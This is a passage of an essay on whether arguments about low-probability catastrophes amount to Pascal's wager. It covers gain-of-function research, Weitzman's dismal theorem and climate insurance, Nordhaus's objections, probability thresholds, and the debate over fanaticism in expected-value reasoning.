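The defenders have since conceded some of this. Imperiale and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how much the experiments had helped surveillance, and that they were better for answering big questions than for making detailed predictions. Adam, Magee and colleagues had already concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) that the expected benefits had yet to appear.

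In defence of his laboratory, Fouchier argued that his viruses had adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well among people. If the viruses are less like a human pandemic strain, however, researchers can also learn less about such a strain from them. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in reply. If three-quarters of the viruses from such experiments are harmless to humans, the risk of the research is only a quarter of what they had estimated. But health officials who used the results to decide which natural viruses to worry about would focus on a harmless one three times out of four.

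Still, the experiments can do some things that the alternatives can't. The defenders' main example is the original H5N1 finding. Before 2011, nobody knew whether the virus had failed to spread between mammals because it couldn't or because the right mutations hadn't yet occurred, and Imperiale and colleagues know of no other experiment that could have settled the question. Lipsitch and Inglesby grant that the result is undeniable for ferrets, but saw no sign that it had changed how governments prepared. A more practical example involves MERS, a coronavirus that does not naturally infect mice. To test treatments, scientists had to alter both the mice and the virus before the animals developed a disease like the human one. They then used these mice to show that remdesivir, a drug first developed for Ebola, also worked against MERS.

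Imperiale and colleagues add that new knowledge often proves useful in ways nobody could have predicted. That is true, but Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that the safer experiments might have unforeseen benefits too. This is the many-gods objection again, this time counting against the defenders of gain-of-function research.

According to Evans, Gryphon found that gain-of-function research was uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public-health goals for influenza, and for 3 of 13 for the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. By that count, Lipsitch and Galvani were right about most of the goals, though the answer may differ from one experiment to the next. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis for the US National Institutes of Health, also recommended judging each project by degrees, partly by how confident one can be that no safer study would be as beneficial. Two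 of the three original accusers, Imperiale and Casadevall, have moved in this direction. Their *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) said that the pandemic had validated some arguments on both sides and suggested a need to rethink the approach to such experiments.

The 2017 rules required officials to consider alternatives, but Evans thinks they set the wrong test. A project qualified only if no equally effective and less risky method could "address the same question". A different method nearly always addresses a slightly different question, so hardly any experiment would fail the test. Evans thinks officials should ask whether safer research could serve the same purpose, such as developing a better vaccine or providing an earlier warning, even if it answered a different scientific question.

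## Is insuring against extreme climate change a wager in disguise?

Economists have usually judged climate policy by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from the warming they think most likely. Some argue instead that the best reason to cut emissions is the smaller chance of far worse warming. They compare the cuts to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Critics have likened this reasoning to Pascal's wager. They have some grounds, because the best-known version of the argument is a theorem with an infinite result. But supporters of the argument have published estimates that put the chance of extreme warming at one percent or more, far higher than the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact or a collider disaster.

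### The charge by name

Paul Krugman wrote in the New York Times Magazine that a "significant chance of utter catastrophe" should count for more in climate policy than the most likely outcome. He credited the argument to the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman. A writer in First Things replied that Krugman had produced an "old-school version of Pascal's Wager", but thought Weitzman's own work was more intelligent.

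The writer objected that Krugman considered only one side of the probabilities, much as Pascal overlooked the possibility of a God who punishes belief. The writer also objected that Pascal needed infinite stakes to outweigh minute odds, whereas Krugman's stakes were finite.

The second objection undermines the charge. Krugman called catastrophe "a realistic possibility", so he wasn't relying on huge stakes to outweigh tiny odds, and an argument with finite stakes and sizeable odds is not Pascal's wager. The first objection would be serious if cutting emissions might cause a disaster about as likely and as bad, but the writer didn't suggest one. A fairer complaint is that Krugman never said how large a "significant" chance was.

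In a 2016 essay on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe*, Lucas Bergkamp called Weitzman's theorem "a mathematical version of Pascal's Wager" and said that both assume an infinite loss. One reader added that anyone who uses the theorem should also go to church every Sunday.

Bergkamp acknowledged two differences. Preventing a climate catastrophe requires enormous public spending, whereas Pascal's bet is private and costs society almost nothing. Research can also improve our estimate of the odds of catastrophe, but nobody can gather evidence about how probable God is. The second difference matters more, because Pascal's argument makes evidence irrelevant. Bergkamp replied that however good the science became, supporters of the theorem could always point to some remaining chance of an infinite loss, but that is true only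 if the loss is infinite.

### Supporters who accept the comparison

Some people who want strong climate policy have welcomed the comparison with Pascal. In 1992 David Orr published a paper called "Pascal's wager and economics in a hotter time". The essay *On God and Probability* presents his argument in a mathematical form that it takes from the historian Naomi Oreskes. Let p be the probability that climate change is real, C the cost of an aggressive policy, E the damage that would occur even with the policy, and V the damage without it. The expected cost of acting is pE + C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pV. Acting is therefore cheaper when

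p > C / (V − E)

Suppose that the policy costs 2 percent of the world's income and reduces the damage from 50 percent to 10 percent. It is worth adopting if p is above 2/40, or 5 percent. If V were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and any possibility of climate change would justify the policy. With a finite V, the decision is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits rather than a Pascal's wager.

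The formula also shows that someone who would act at any probability isn't necessarily reasoning like Pascal. If cleaner air alone is worth more than the policy costs, C is negative and acting makes sense even if climate change isn't real. For people who think the policy would hardly reduce the damage, V is close to E, and even near-certainty might not be enough to justify acting.

In *Climate Change*, Wagner and Weitzman mention that some people call the case for avoiding catastrophic warming a variant of Pascal's wager. They themselves call it the "Dismal Dilemma". They don't say whether the comparison is fair.

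Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham accepts the charge more fully. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2017 draft paper for a workshop, he writes that Weitzman, whether or not he realised it, was "advocating Pascalian wagering". Rendall thinks Pascal was right that what we should do can differ from what we should believe. For example, most homeowners insure their houses even though hardly any of them believe their house will burn down next year.

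Rendall agrees with the critics that infinite stakes would make the argument useless, because cutting emissions might also end in disaster, for example by causing a depression that leads to nuclear war. But Rendall doesn't think Weitzman meant an infinite loss literally. If the loss is finite, we can ask which policy is more likely to lead to permanent disaster, and Rendall's answer is high emissions.

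### How the dismal theorem works

Weitzman's result, which he called the dismal theorem, concerns whether losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Suppose a disaster can come in many sizes, each twice as bad as the one before. In one version, each size is 0.6 times as likely as the one before, and in the other, 0.4 times.

| Loss | Probability (0.6 version) | Probability × loss | Probability (0.4 version) | Probability × loss |
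|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.48 | 24% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 14.4% | 0.58 | 9.6% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 8.6% | 0.69 | 3.8% | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.24% | 2.48 | 0.006% | 0.06 |

The expected loss is the sum of the products for every size, including those the table leaves out. In the 0.6 version each product is larger than the last, so the sum grows without limit. In the 0.4 version the products shrink, and the sum is 3. Pascal's table contains an infinite reward, but every individual loss in these two versions is finite. The expected loss in the 0.6 version is infinite only because it adds up an endless list of growing products.

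*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) showed how climate change might resemble the 0.6 version. Much of the uncertainty is about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. If the possible outcomes followed a bell curve and scientists knew its exact width, extreme outcomes would be so improbable that we could almost ignore them. But scientists have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and may underestimate it. Allowing for this produces a fat tail, in which outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. More evidence makes extreme outcomes less probable, but no finite amount makes the tail thin.

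The other half of the theorem is about how much people value extra money when they have very little. In a standard economic formula, with a common value for people's aversion to risk, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. Someone reduced to a tenth of their present consumption would value an extra dollar 100 times as much as they do now, and someone reduced to a hundredth would value it 10,000 times as much. This value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

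Weitzman then asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on the average value of that unit across all possible futures. As futures get worse, the value of the extra unit rises faster than their probability falls, so the average has no limit. Taken literally, this means people today should give up everything they have to guarantee one extra unit.

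Weitzman didn't take it literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and this keeps the average finite. He linked the minimum to how highly we value avoiding a catastrophe, which he expressed as a multiple of present consumption, λ. If q is the probability of the catastrophe, his assumptions imply that the largest share of consumption worth paying to remove the risk is

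qλ / (1 + qλ)

Weitzman's example assumes a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life and sets λ at 1,000. The result is about 83 percent of everything we consume. If λ is 100 instead, roughly the multiple that economists apply to a single human life, the share falls to 33 percent. If λ stays at 1,000 but the catastrophe is a thousand times less likely, the share falls to 0.5 percent.

Once the loss has a limit, its probability matters a great deal, so this version of the argument is not Pascal's wager. Its weakness is that it also depends heavily on λ, the value of civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

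### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose model of climate policy Weitzman had criticised, answered him in several papers. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

One of these conditions is the formula for the value of money. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines that an asteroid has a minute chance of hitting the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000 (1 followed by a million zeros). This is in substance the charge of Pascal's wager, and it is correct about a formula that sets no limit on how bad the loss of consumption can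 be. Nordhaus proposes treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, because real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when removing it would be enormously expensive.

Nordhaus also raised a version of the many-gods objection, that the theorem would apply equally to rogue weeds, strangelets, asteroids and alien invaders. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he warned that if we accepted the theorem we would probably "drown in a sea of anxiety".

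Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that infinity was "a side show". Anyone can remove it by capping the loss, he wrote, but the answer then depends on the cap. In the 0.6 version of the earlier series, raising the cap from 1,024 to about a million raises the expected loss from about 17 to 113. In the 0.4 version, the same change raises it only from 2.8 to 3.0. For a problem like the 0.6 version, a calculation can look precise and still depend mostly on a cap chosen with little evidence.

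Weitzman had already addressed the "sea of anxiety" objection in 2009 by comparing climate change with other feared catastrophes. Genetically modified crops worried him less, because nature has tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years and the wild plants that survived are hard to displace. Asteroids also worried him less, because astronomers know something about their orbits and how often they hit. He estimated that extreme warming was thousands of times more likely over two centuries than the impact of a very large asteroid. Readers can dispute these judgements, but they are based on evidence, which plays no part in Pascal's argument.

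Nordhaus tried to check whether real economic disasters have a tail fat enough for Weitzman's theorem, using falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version, the expected value becomes infinite only if people's aversion to risk is greater than one plus an exponent that measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. The exponent was about 4.2 for all large falls in output and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Aversion to risk would therefore have to be above about 5.2 in the first case or 3.4 in the second, whereas Weitzman used 2.

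This evidence is useful but not conclusive. Most of the worst falls in the record came from wars or swings in commodity prices, and they struck countries that could still trade with others or receive aid. Losses from a disaster that struck every country at once might have a quite different tail. Weitzman argued that we can learn little about such events from past experience.

Nordhaus illustrates the question with earthquakes. Planners who consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century might keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. If they then include rarer and stronger earthquakes, the safe distance may grow for a while and then settle, in which case the rare earthquakes matter but the planners can still choose a distance. Or it may keep growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and so on, so that no distance is ever enough. The insurance argument requires only the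 first case. Nordhaus agreed that rare events can be extremely important, but he found no good evidence that climate change is like the second case.

### What are the odds?

In 2009, Weitzman estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had cited in 2007. For each study, he took the value that sensitivity had a 5 percent chance of exceeding, and these values averaged 7°C. He then raised this to 11.5°C to allow for warming that releases more greenhouse gases, for example by thawing permafrost.

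Nordhaus objected to the averaging. If one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, the small one will give a very wide range, and averaging the two ranges will make us look much more uncertain than pooling the data would. In Nordhaus's example, the averaged figure is about 18 times too high. Weitzman's figures do seem too high, but probably by less, because the climate studies overlap more than the two in the example.

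In 2011 Weitzman compared two probability curves for climate sensitivity, one with a fat tail and one with a thin tail. He fitted both to a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

At 10°C the two curves differ by a factor of 20,000, although they match at the most likely values. Anyone whose argument depends on 10°C of warming therefore has to defend a particular curve. At 6°C the curves differ by only a factor of three, and both give a probability that most people would take seriously if it were a risk to their house.

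The evidence has improved since then. In 2007 the IPCC put climate sensitivity at 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, and said it could not exclude much higher values. In 2021 it kept the best estimate but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and judged it very likely that the true value lies between 2 and 5°C. That leaves roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman's fat-tailed curve puts that chance at about 11 percent and his thin-tailed curve at about 8 percent, so both now look somewhat pessimistic.

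Wagner and Weitzman give the best-known estimate, a chance of slightly more than 10 percent that the planet will eventually warm by 6°C or more. They calculated it from the International Energy Agency's emissions projections at the time, and the warming might take centuries to arrive. Wagner adds in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters* that the estimate applies "without a major course correction".

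Expected emissions have fallen since then. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. This is a central estimate, so it doesn't directly contradict a 10 percent chance of much greater warming later. But with lower expected emissions and a narrower range for climate sensitivity, the chance of 6°C is probably below 10 percent today. Even a 1 percent chance would be over a thousand times the estimated chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth this century.

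The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that the extreme risk is real but that "we cannot pretend" to know the probabilities, and they criticised Nordhaus's work for neglecting that risk. They may be right that precise figures are misleading, but anyone arguing for insurance needs at least a rough idea of the odds to tell when the premium is too high.

### Buying the insurance

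The insurance argument can work when the possible loss is limited, as a calculation shows. Suppose that 6°C of warming would halve the world's income, and that cutting emissions would reduce the chance of it from 10 percent to 2 percent. Lowering the chance of losing half of income by 8 percentage points prevents an average loss of 4 percent of income. The cuts are worth making at any cost below that, even for people who are not particularly averse to risk. If both probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the cuts would be worth only 0.004 percent of income.

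Cutting emissions could plausibly change the odds that much. On Weitzman's fat-tailed curve, holding greenhouse gases at a level equivalent to 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 700 reduces the chance of warming of 5°C or more from 25 percent to 6.5 percent. On the thin-tailed curve, the chance falls from 29 percent to 2 percent. The reduction is larger on the thin-tailed curve, so this case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on a fat tail.

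The size of the assumed loss is harder to defend. The formula in Nordhaus's model implies that 6°C of warming would cost 8 percent of output, and with that figure the same cuts are worth 0.64 percent of income instead of 4 percent. At 10°C, the formula gives a loss of only 19 percent. Weitzman found this hard to believe. He cited a study which estimated that, with 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outside would be fatal. He acknowledged that Nordhaus had not designed the formula for such temperatures.

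Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison with house insurance. Fire insurance covers the coming year, but the worst warming would take centuries to arrive. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a loss 200 years away counts for about a seventh of the same loss today, and at 3 percent for less than a three-hundredth. Someone who prefers the higher rate could accept every probability above and still refuse to pay much, because they disagree about what we owe to future people.

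Critics of the theorem also suggested learning more before spending heavily. This works well for an asteroid such as 2024 YR4, because a few months of observation can show that it will miss. It works less well for the climate, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that by the time we found out the climate was unusually sensitive, it might be too late to do much about it. Weitzman noted that if carbon dioxide reached 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, about 650 would remain after a century and about 500 after a thousand years.

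People also have to decide which experts to believe. Weitzman compared this to a homeowner hearing from two equally credible advisers, one who says the house needs fire insurance and one who says it doesn't. He thought the owner shouldn't simply toss a coin, because needing insurance and not having it is much worse than buying it unnecessarily.

Rendall supplied numbers for this. One adviser puts the chance of fire at 1 in 10,000 a year and the other at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the first is more likely to be right, by 60 percent to 40. The insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 in a fire. If the owner listened only to the first adviser, the policy would be worth $50 a year, less than its price. Weighting both estimates gives a 0.046 percent chance of fire, which makes the policy worth about $230, so the owner should buy it. The more worrying adviser greatly influences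 the decision, but only because the owner gives that adviser a 40 percent chance of being right. At 20 percent, the policy would be worth $140 and the owner should refuse it.

Rendall's conclusion is stronger than this example can support. He proposes a practical rule against gambling with humanity's future, instead of calculating costs and benefits each time. A rule with no exceptions would treat the loss as infinite, which he says it is not. He limits the rule to a few dangers where we understand how the disaster would happen, such as climate change and nuclear war, which makes it much less paralysing. But even for those dangers, someone has to decide how much to give up for more safety.

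### One percent is not a certainty

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US vice president, Dick Cheney, said that the government should respond to a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear bomb as if it were "a certainty". This became known as the one percent doctrine. Wagner compares it with the precautionary principle that many environmentalists support, and argues that Cheney was wrong because "probabilities matter".

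Wagner compares the risk of extreme warming with the risks from strangelets and asteroids. He quotes upper limits on the chance of a strangelet disaster from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year. He thinks physicists should weigh this risk against the benefits of colliders, but that nobody should act as if the machines were certain to destroy the Earth. He considers a large asteroid impact more likely than a strangelet disaster, and supports spending $2 to $3 billion to test a way of deflecting an asteroid. He puts the chance of extreme warming at 10 percent, and wants governments to put a price on carbon.

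Cheney's rule treats a 1 percent chance as a certainty. This multiplies the expected loss by 100, so it could justify paying up to 100 times too much for protection. The rule can also lead to contradictions. If a war has a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear attack and a 1 percent chance of provoking one, then under the rule we should both fight the war and avoid it.

Treating a possible catastrophe as certain would even defeat the case for climate insurance, because reducing its chance from 10 percent to 2 percent would then achieve nothing. People who want to insure against extreme warming therefore have to take its probability into account. Wagner adds that Cheney, who treated a 1 percent chance as a certainty, would have been just as wrong to treat it as zero.

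### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a way to be more cautious than expected-value calculations recommend while still taking probabilities into account. In her example, someone must choose between law school, with a 99 percent chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10 percent chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth nothing. The expected value of law is 0.99 and that of music is 1, so music is slightly better by the standard theory. Buchak thinks a reasonable person may care more about avoiding failure than this theory allows. Such a person might square the probability of success before multiplying it by the value of the career, which lowers the value of law school to 0.98 and that of music school to 0.1.

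In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) applies the same idea to emissions. In her illustrative example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5 percent chance of 6°C of warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and a 95 percent chance of an outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions reduces the chance of 6°C to 1 percent but lowers the value of the good outcome to 0. The ordinary expected values are −25 for unrestricted emissions and −100 for limits, so the standard theory favours unrestricted emissions.

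A very cautious person might raise the probability of the better outcome to the power of 2.5. The 5 percent chance of disaster then gets about 12 percent of the weight, and the 1 percent chance gets 2.5 percent. The values become about −764 for unrestricted emissions and −248 for limits, so this person prefers limits.

Buchak argues that we should make this choice for future people because we can't ask them how much risk they would accept. Her example is a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without working belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. She concludes that when we don't know what risks someone would take, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be.

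Her method differs from Pascal's wager because changing the odds or the values of the outcomes can change the result. Even the cautious person would choose unrestricted emissions if the two chances of disaster were a thousand times smaller, or if the good outcome under unrestricted emissions were worth more than about 1,090 instead of 500. A rule based only on the worst case would rank the two policies equally, because the worst case is −10,000 under both.

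The method is open to doubt in other ways. Buchak admits that she is speculating about how cautious a reasonable person can be, and in her example the choice of policy depends on the answer. Her simple model also leaves out disasters that the limits might cause. If strict limits had a real chance of causing a lasting depression or a war, future people would presumably want us to be just as cautious about those outcomes, which would then need extra weight too.

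## How small is too small, and which probability counts?

Critics who call an argument a Pascal's wager often mean that the disaster is too unlikely to matter. In the four debates, the main published probabilities range from about 1 in 150 million to slightly more than 1 in 10.

| Danger | Probability | Period | Who stated it | Expected deaths in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid 10 km or more across | 1 in 150 million | A century | Newberry | About 50 |
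| Impact of an asteroid 1 to 10 km across | 1 in 120,000 | A century | Newberry | About 16,000 |
| Strangelets from RHIC destroy the Earth | At most 1 in 50 million | Ten years of running | Dar and colleagues | At most 120 |
| An accident anywhere in the US starts a pandemic | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A year | Gryphon Scientific | 80 to 80,000 |
| An accident at one laboratory starts a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | 2,000 to 1.6 million |
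| Warming of 6°C or more | Slightly over 1 in 10 | Eventually, perhaps after centuries | Wagner and Weitzman | Not given |

The asteroid figures assume that the larger object would kill everyone and the smaller one 1.9 billion people. The rows are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods, but the highest probability is about 15 million times the lowest. Nobody can dismiss all four dangers just by calling their odds tiny. Even the lowest figure is more than 60 million times the chance that persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet in Bostrom's story.

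Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, has said that Pascal's wager is fallacious because its probability is low, not because its stakes are high. That doesn't fit Pascal's own table, which gives the same answer at even odds, but it describes well what goes wrong when the stakes are finite. It leaves open how low a probability has to be before the reasoning goes wrong.

### Risks of one in a million

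Gregory Lewis proposes a deliberately cautious answer in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*. People routinely guard against risks between one in a thousand and one in a million, and others consider this prudent. Lewis concludes that risks in this range or higher should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging, though a chance of 1 in 10⁶⁰ might be different.

Jet engines, for example, fail about once in every 400,000 hours of flight. Airliners have more than one engine so that they can land safely after a failure, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Lewis puts the chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash at no more than one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped a briefing would almost certainly land safely, but nobody thinks that pilots who prepare have fallen for Pascal's mugging. Lewis makes a similar point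 about buildings, which collapse perhaps once in a million building-years, partly because inspectors are thorough, although any one inspection makes very little difference.

Regulators also pay attention to risks of this size. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable, and a 1 in 10,000 chance as the most an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. Between those levels, companies have to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction. These limits apply to the risk to one person. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year, so a limit that is sensible for one person may be far too loose for a disaster that would kill everyone.

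A weakness of Lewis's examples is that the precautions involve little sacrifice. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used seat belts and helmets to make a similar argument. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. That seems right. If a life is worth $9.1 million, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $9.10, which is enough to justify putting on a seat belt but not giving up a year's salary.

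Lewis's main conclusion, that a probability of one in a million is not in itself a reason to stop calculating, holds despite this objection. Lewis accepts that airlines may spend too much on safety, or that asteroid researchers could do more good elsewhere. If so, the reason is that the expected benefits don't justify the money or effort, and someone has to do the calculation to find that out.

### Drawing a line

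A more radical proposal is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, suggested this in 1714 while discussing a puzzle now known as the St. Petersburg game. In a modern version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8). There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

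The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, so only the first 13 tosses count and the game is worth $13. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets it far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, although he thinks people may reasonably differ about the exact figure. At his threshold, the first 50 tosses count and the game is worth $50. He argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who always follow expected value will in some situations needlessly end up "poor and on death's door", and that very small probabilities should therefore count as zero whatever the stakes.

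Either threshold would have let Bostrom's Pascal keep his wallet, because he thought the mugger had only a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest. In the table, Buffon's threshold would exclude both kinds of asteroid and the strangelets, but Monton's would exclude nothing. Critics who accept Monton's threshold therefore can't use it against the published figures in any of the four debates.

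Risks that each fall below a threshold can together exceed it, which is a problem for thresholds in general. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next 24 hours, and Buffon thought such a man would ignore it. The man might ignore it on any given day, but the same daily chance adds up to about 3.6 percent over a year. A man with a family to support would be foolish to ignore that.

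### Slicing a risk

At the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, one laboratory has a 0.01 percent chance of starting a pandemic in a year, or about 1 in 3.7 million per day. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a million would take the yearly risk seriously but ignore the daily one, and so would always approve the same work if the director asked for permission one day at a time.

Lewis describes the same problem with crossing the road, and roughly estimates that crossing once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Under Buffon's rule, nobody would need to look. But someone who crossed one road a day for 80 years without looking would have about a 20 percent chance of serious injury.

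Adding up a risk over a longer period can also push it over the threshold. The chance of an impact by an asteroid 10 kilometres across is 1 in 150 million per century, but over 15,000 years it reaches 1 in a million. Fixing the period at one year would solve this problem, but a risk can also be divided by place or by cause. A government could split a research programme among a hundred small laboratories so that the risk from each fell below the threshold.

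Lewis suggests taking a risk seriously if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. This rule would cover the laboratory, but it might also cover almost everything else, depending on which divisions count as reasonable.

Aviation regulators avoid the problem by starting with the total risk. American and European rules require any system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. The regulators decided that the combined chance of all such failures should be no more than about one in 10 million an hour, assumed that there were about 100 of them, and divided. A tiny threshold for each failure makes sense here because the regulators had already decided how much risk was acceptable overall.

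Beckstead and Thomas (2020) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that outcomes can also be divided into less probable ones. Suppose we ignore outcomes with a probability below one in a billion, and someone offers us an extra year of happy life. We could describe this as one certain outcome, or as a trillion slightly different happy years, each with a probability below the threshold. On the second description, we would have to ignore every possible result of the offer. Similarly, a pandemic that kills exactly 20,000,001 people is extremely unlikely, but that is no reason to ignore pandemics.

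Beckstead and Thomas consider a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small fraction of the probability at each end, except to break ties. The result then doesn't depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. But the rule gives strange results near its threshold. Helping one person with a probability just above the threshold would be at least as good as helping 10⁸⁰ people with a probability just below it, even if the two probabilities differed by less than a trillionth of a percent.

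Tail discounting also doesn't exclude small changes to a large risk. If humanity had a 10 percent chance of extinction, that chance would be far too high to discount, so someone who followed the rule might still make great sacrifices to reduce it by one part in a trillion. A critic who objects to acting on tiny differences in probability would need another rule.

### Why no simple rule works

Without a probability threshold, maximizing expected value can lead to fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with a choice between charities. Charity A is certain to save one person. Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, so it saves ten on average, and many donors would choose it. Charity C has a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000, which is also ten on average. The series continues to Charity Z, which has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. It still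 saves ten on average, but a donor who chose it over Charity A would almost certainly let one person die without saving anyone else.

Most people would like to stop somewhere between B and Z. Beckstead and Thomas use a story about a dying person to explain why that is hard. God gives this person a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9 percent. That seems a good trade. The devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person soon dies.

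There are three ways to respond. We can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. We can refuse one of them, which they call timid, because it means turning down a vastly greater reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or we can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

Setting a threshold doesn't avoid the choice. Someone who used Buffon's would make about 9,200 trades and then refuse the next, though it was almost identical to the last. By then the ticket would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, so they would very probably die soon anyway.

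Timidity is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose someone thinks a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas ask this person to imagine a raffle with a 10 percent chance of drawing a golden ticket, which saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change the mechanism so that the ticket saves 10,000 people, but with a 1 percent chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. The next version has the same chance of a fault and saves 100,000 people, or 998 if the fault occurs. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an enormous number of people, and saves nobody if there is a fault. If every step was an improvement, the last version must be better than the first, which is what the timid person denied.

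*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting fanaticism has other drawbacks, including that our choices might depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. The value of saving a life today then depends on how close the world already is to that limit. That depends on how well everyone else's life has gone, so a government might need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to build a telescope.

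Fanaticism also has serious problems. A fanatic who maximises expected value prefers a St. Petersburg game to any prize the game could pay, because every prize is finite and the game's expected value is infinite. After winning $1,024, or even a trillion dollars, they would pay to exchange the winnings for another game. They know before the first toss that they will want to trade away whatever they win.

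Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that rational people can give very different weights to tiny probabilities, but that the most extreme views on both sides are irrational. One of Tarsney's arguments is against people who would always choose a small certain improvement over a tiny shift in probability, however much is at stake. In a version with round numbers, a lottery has a million equally likely tickets, each of which would save at least a million lives. The first change adds one life to every ticket and subtracts a million from ticket 1. People who ignore one-in-a-million differences would welcome this, since it saves an extra life for certain and the loss affects only one ticket. The second change does the same with ticket 2, and so on. After a million changes, every ticket has gained and lost a million lives, so the lottery is the same as at the start,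 even though these people considered every change an improvement.

Tarsney also argues that the choice of theory often matters less in practice. We are very uncertain how much good and bad there is in the world apart from what we do. If the stakes of a decision are small compared with that uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value will usually also give the better chance of reaching any given total value. Even people who reject fanaticism should then choose it. Tarsney thinks this plausibly applies to voting, but finds it less clear for attempts to prevent human extinction, where the stakes are much larger. Tarsney also assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of everyone's lives.

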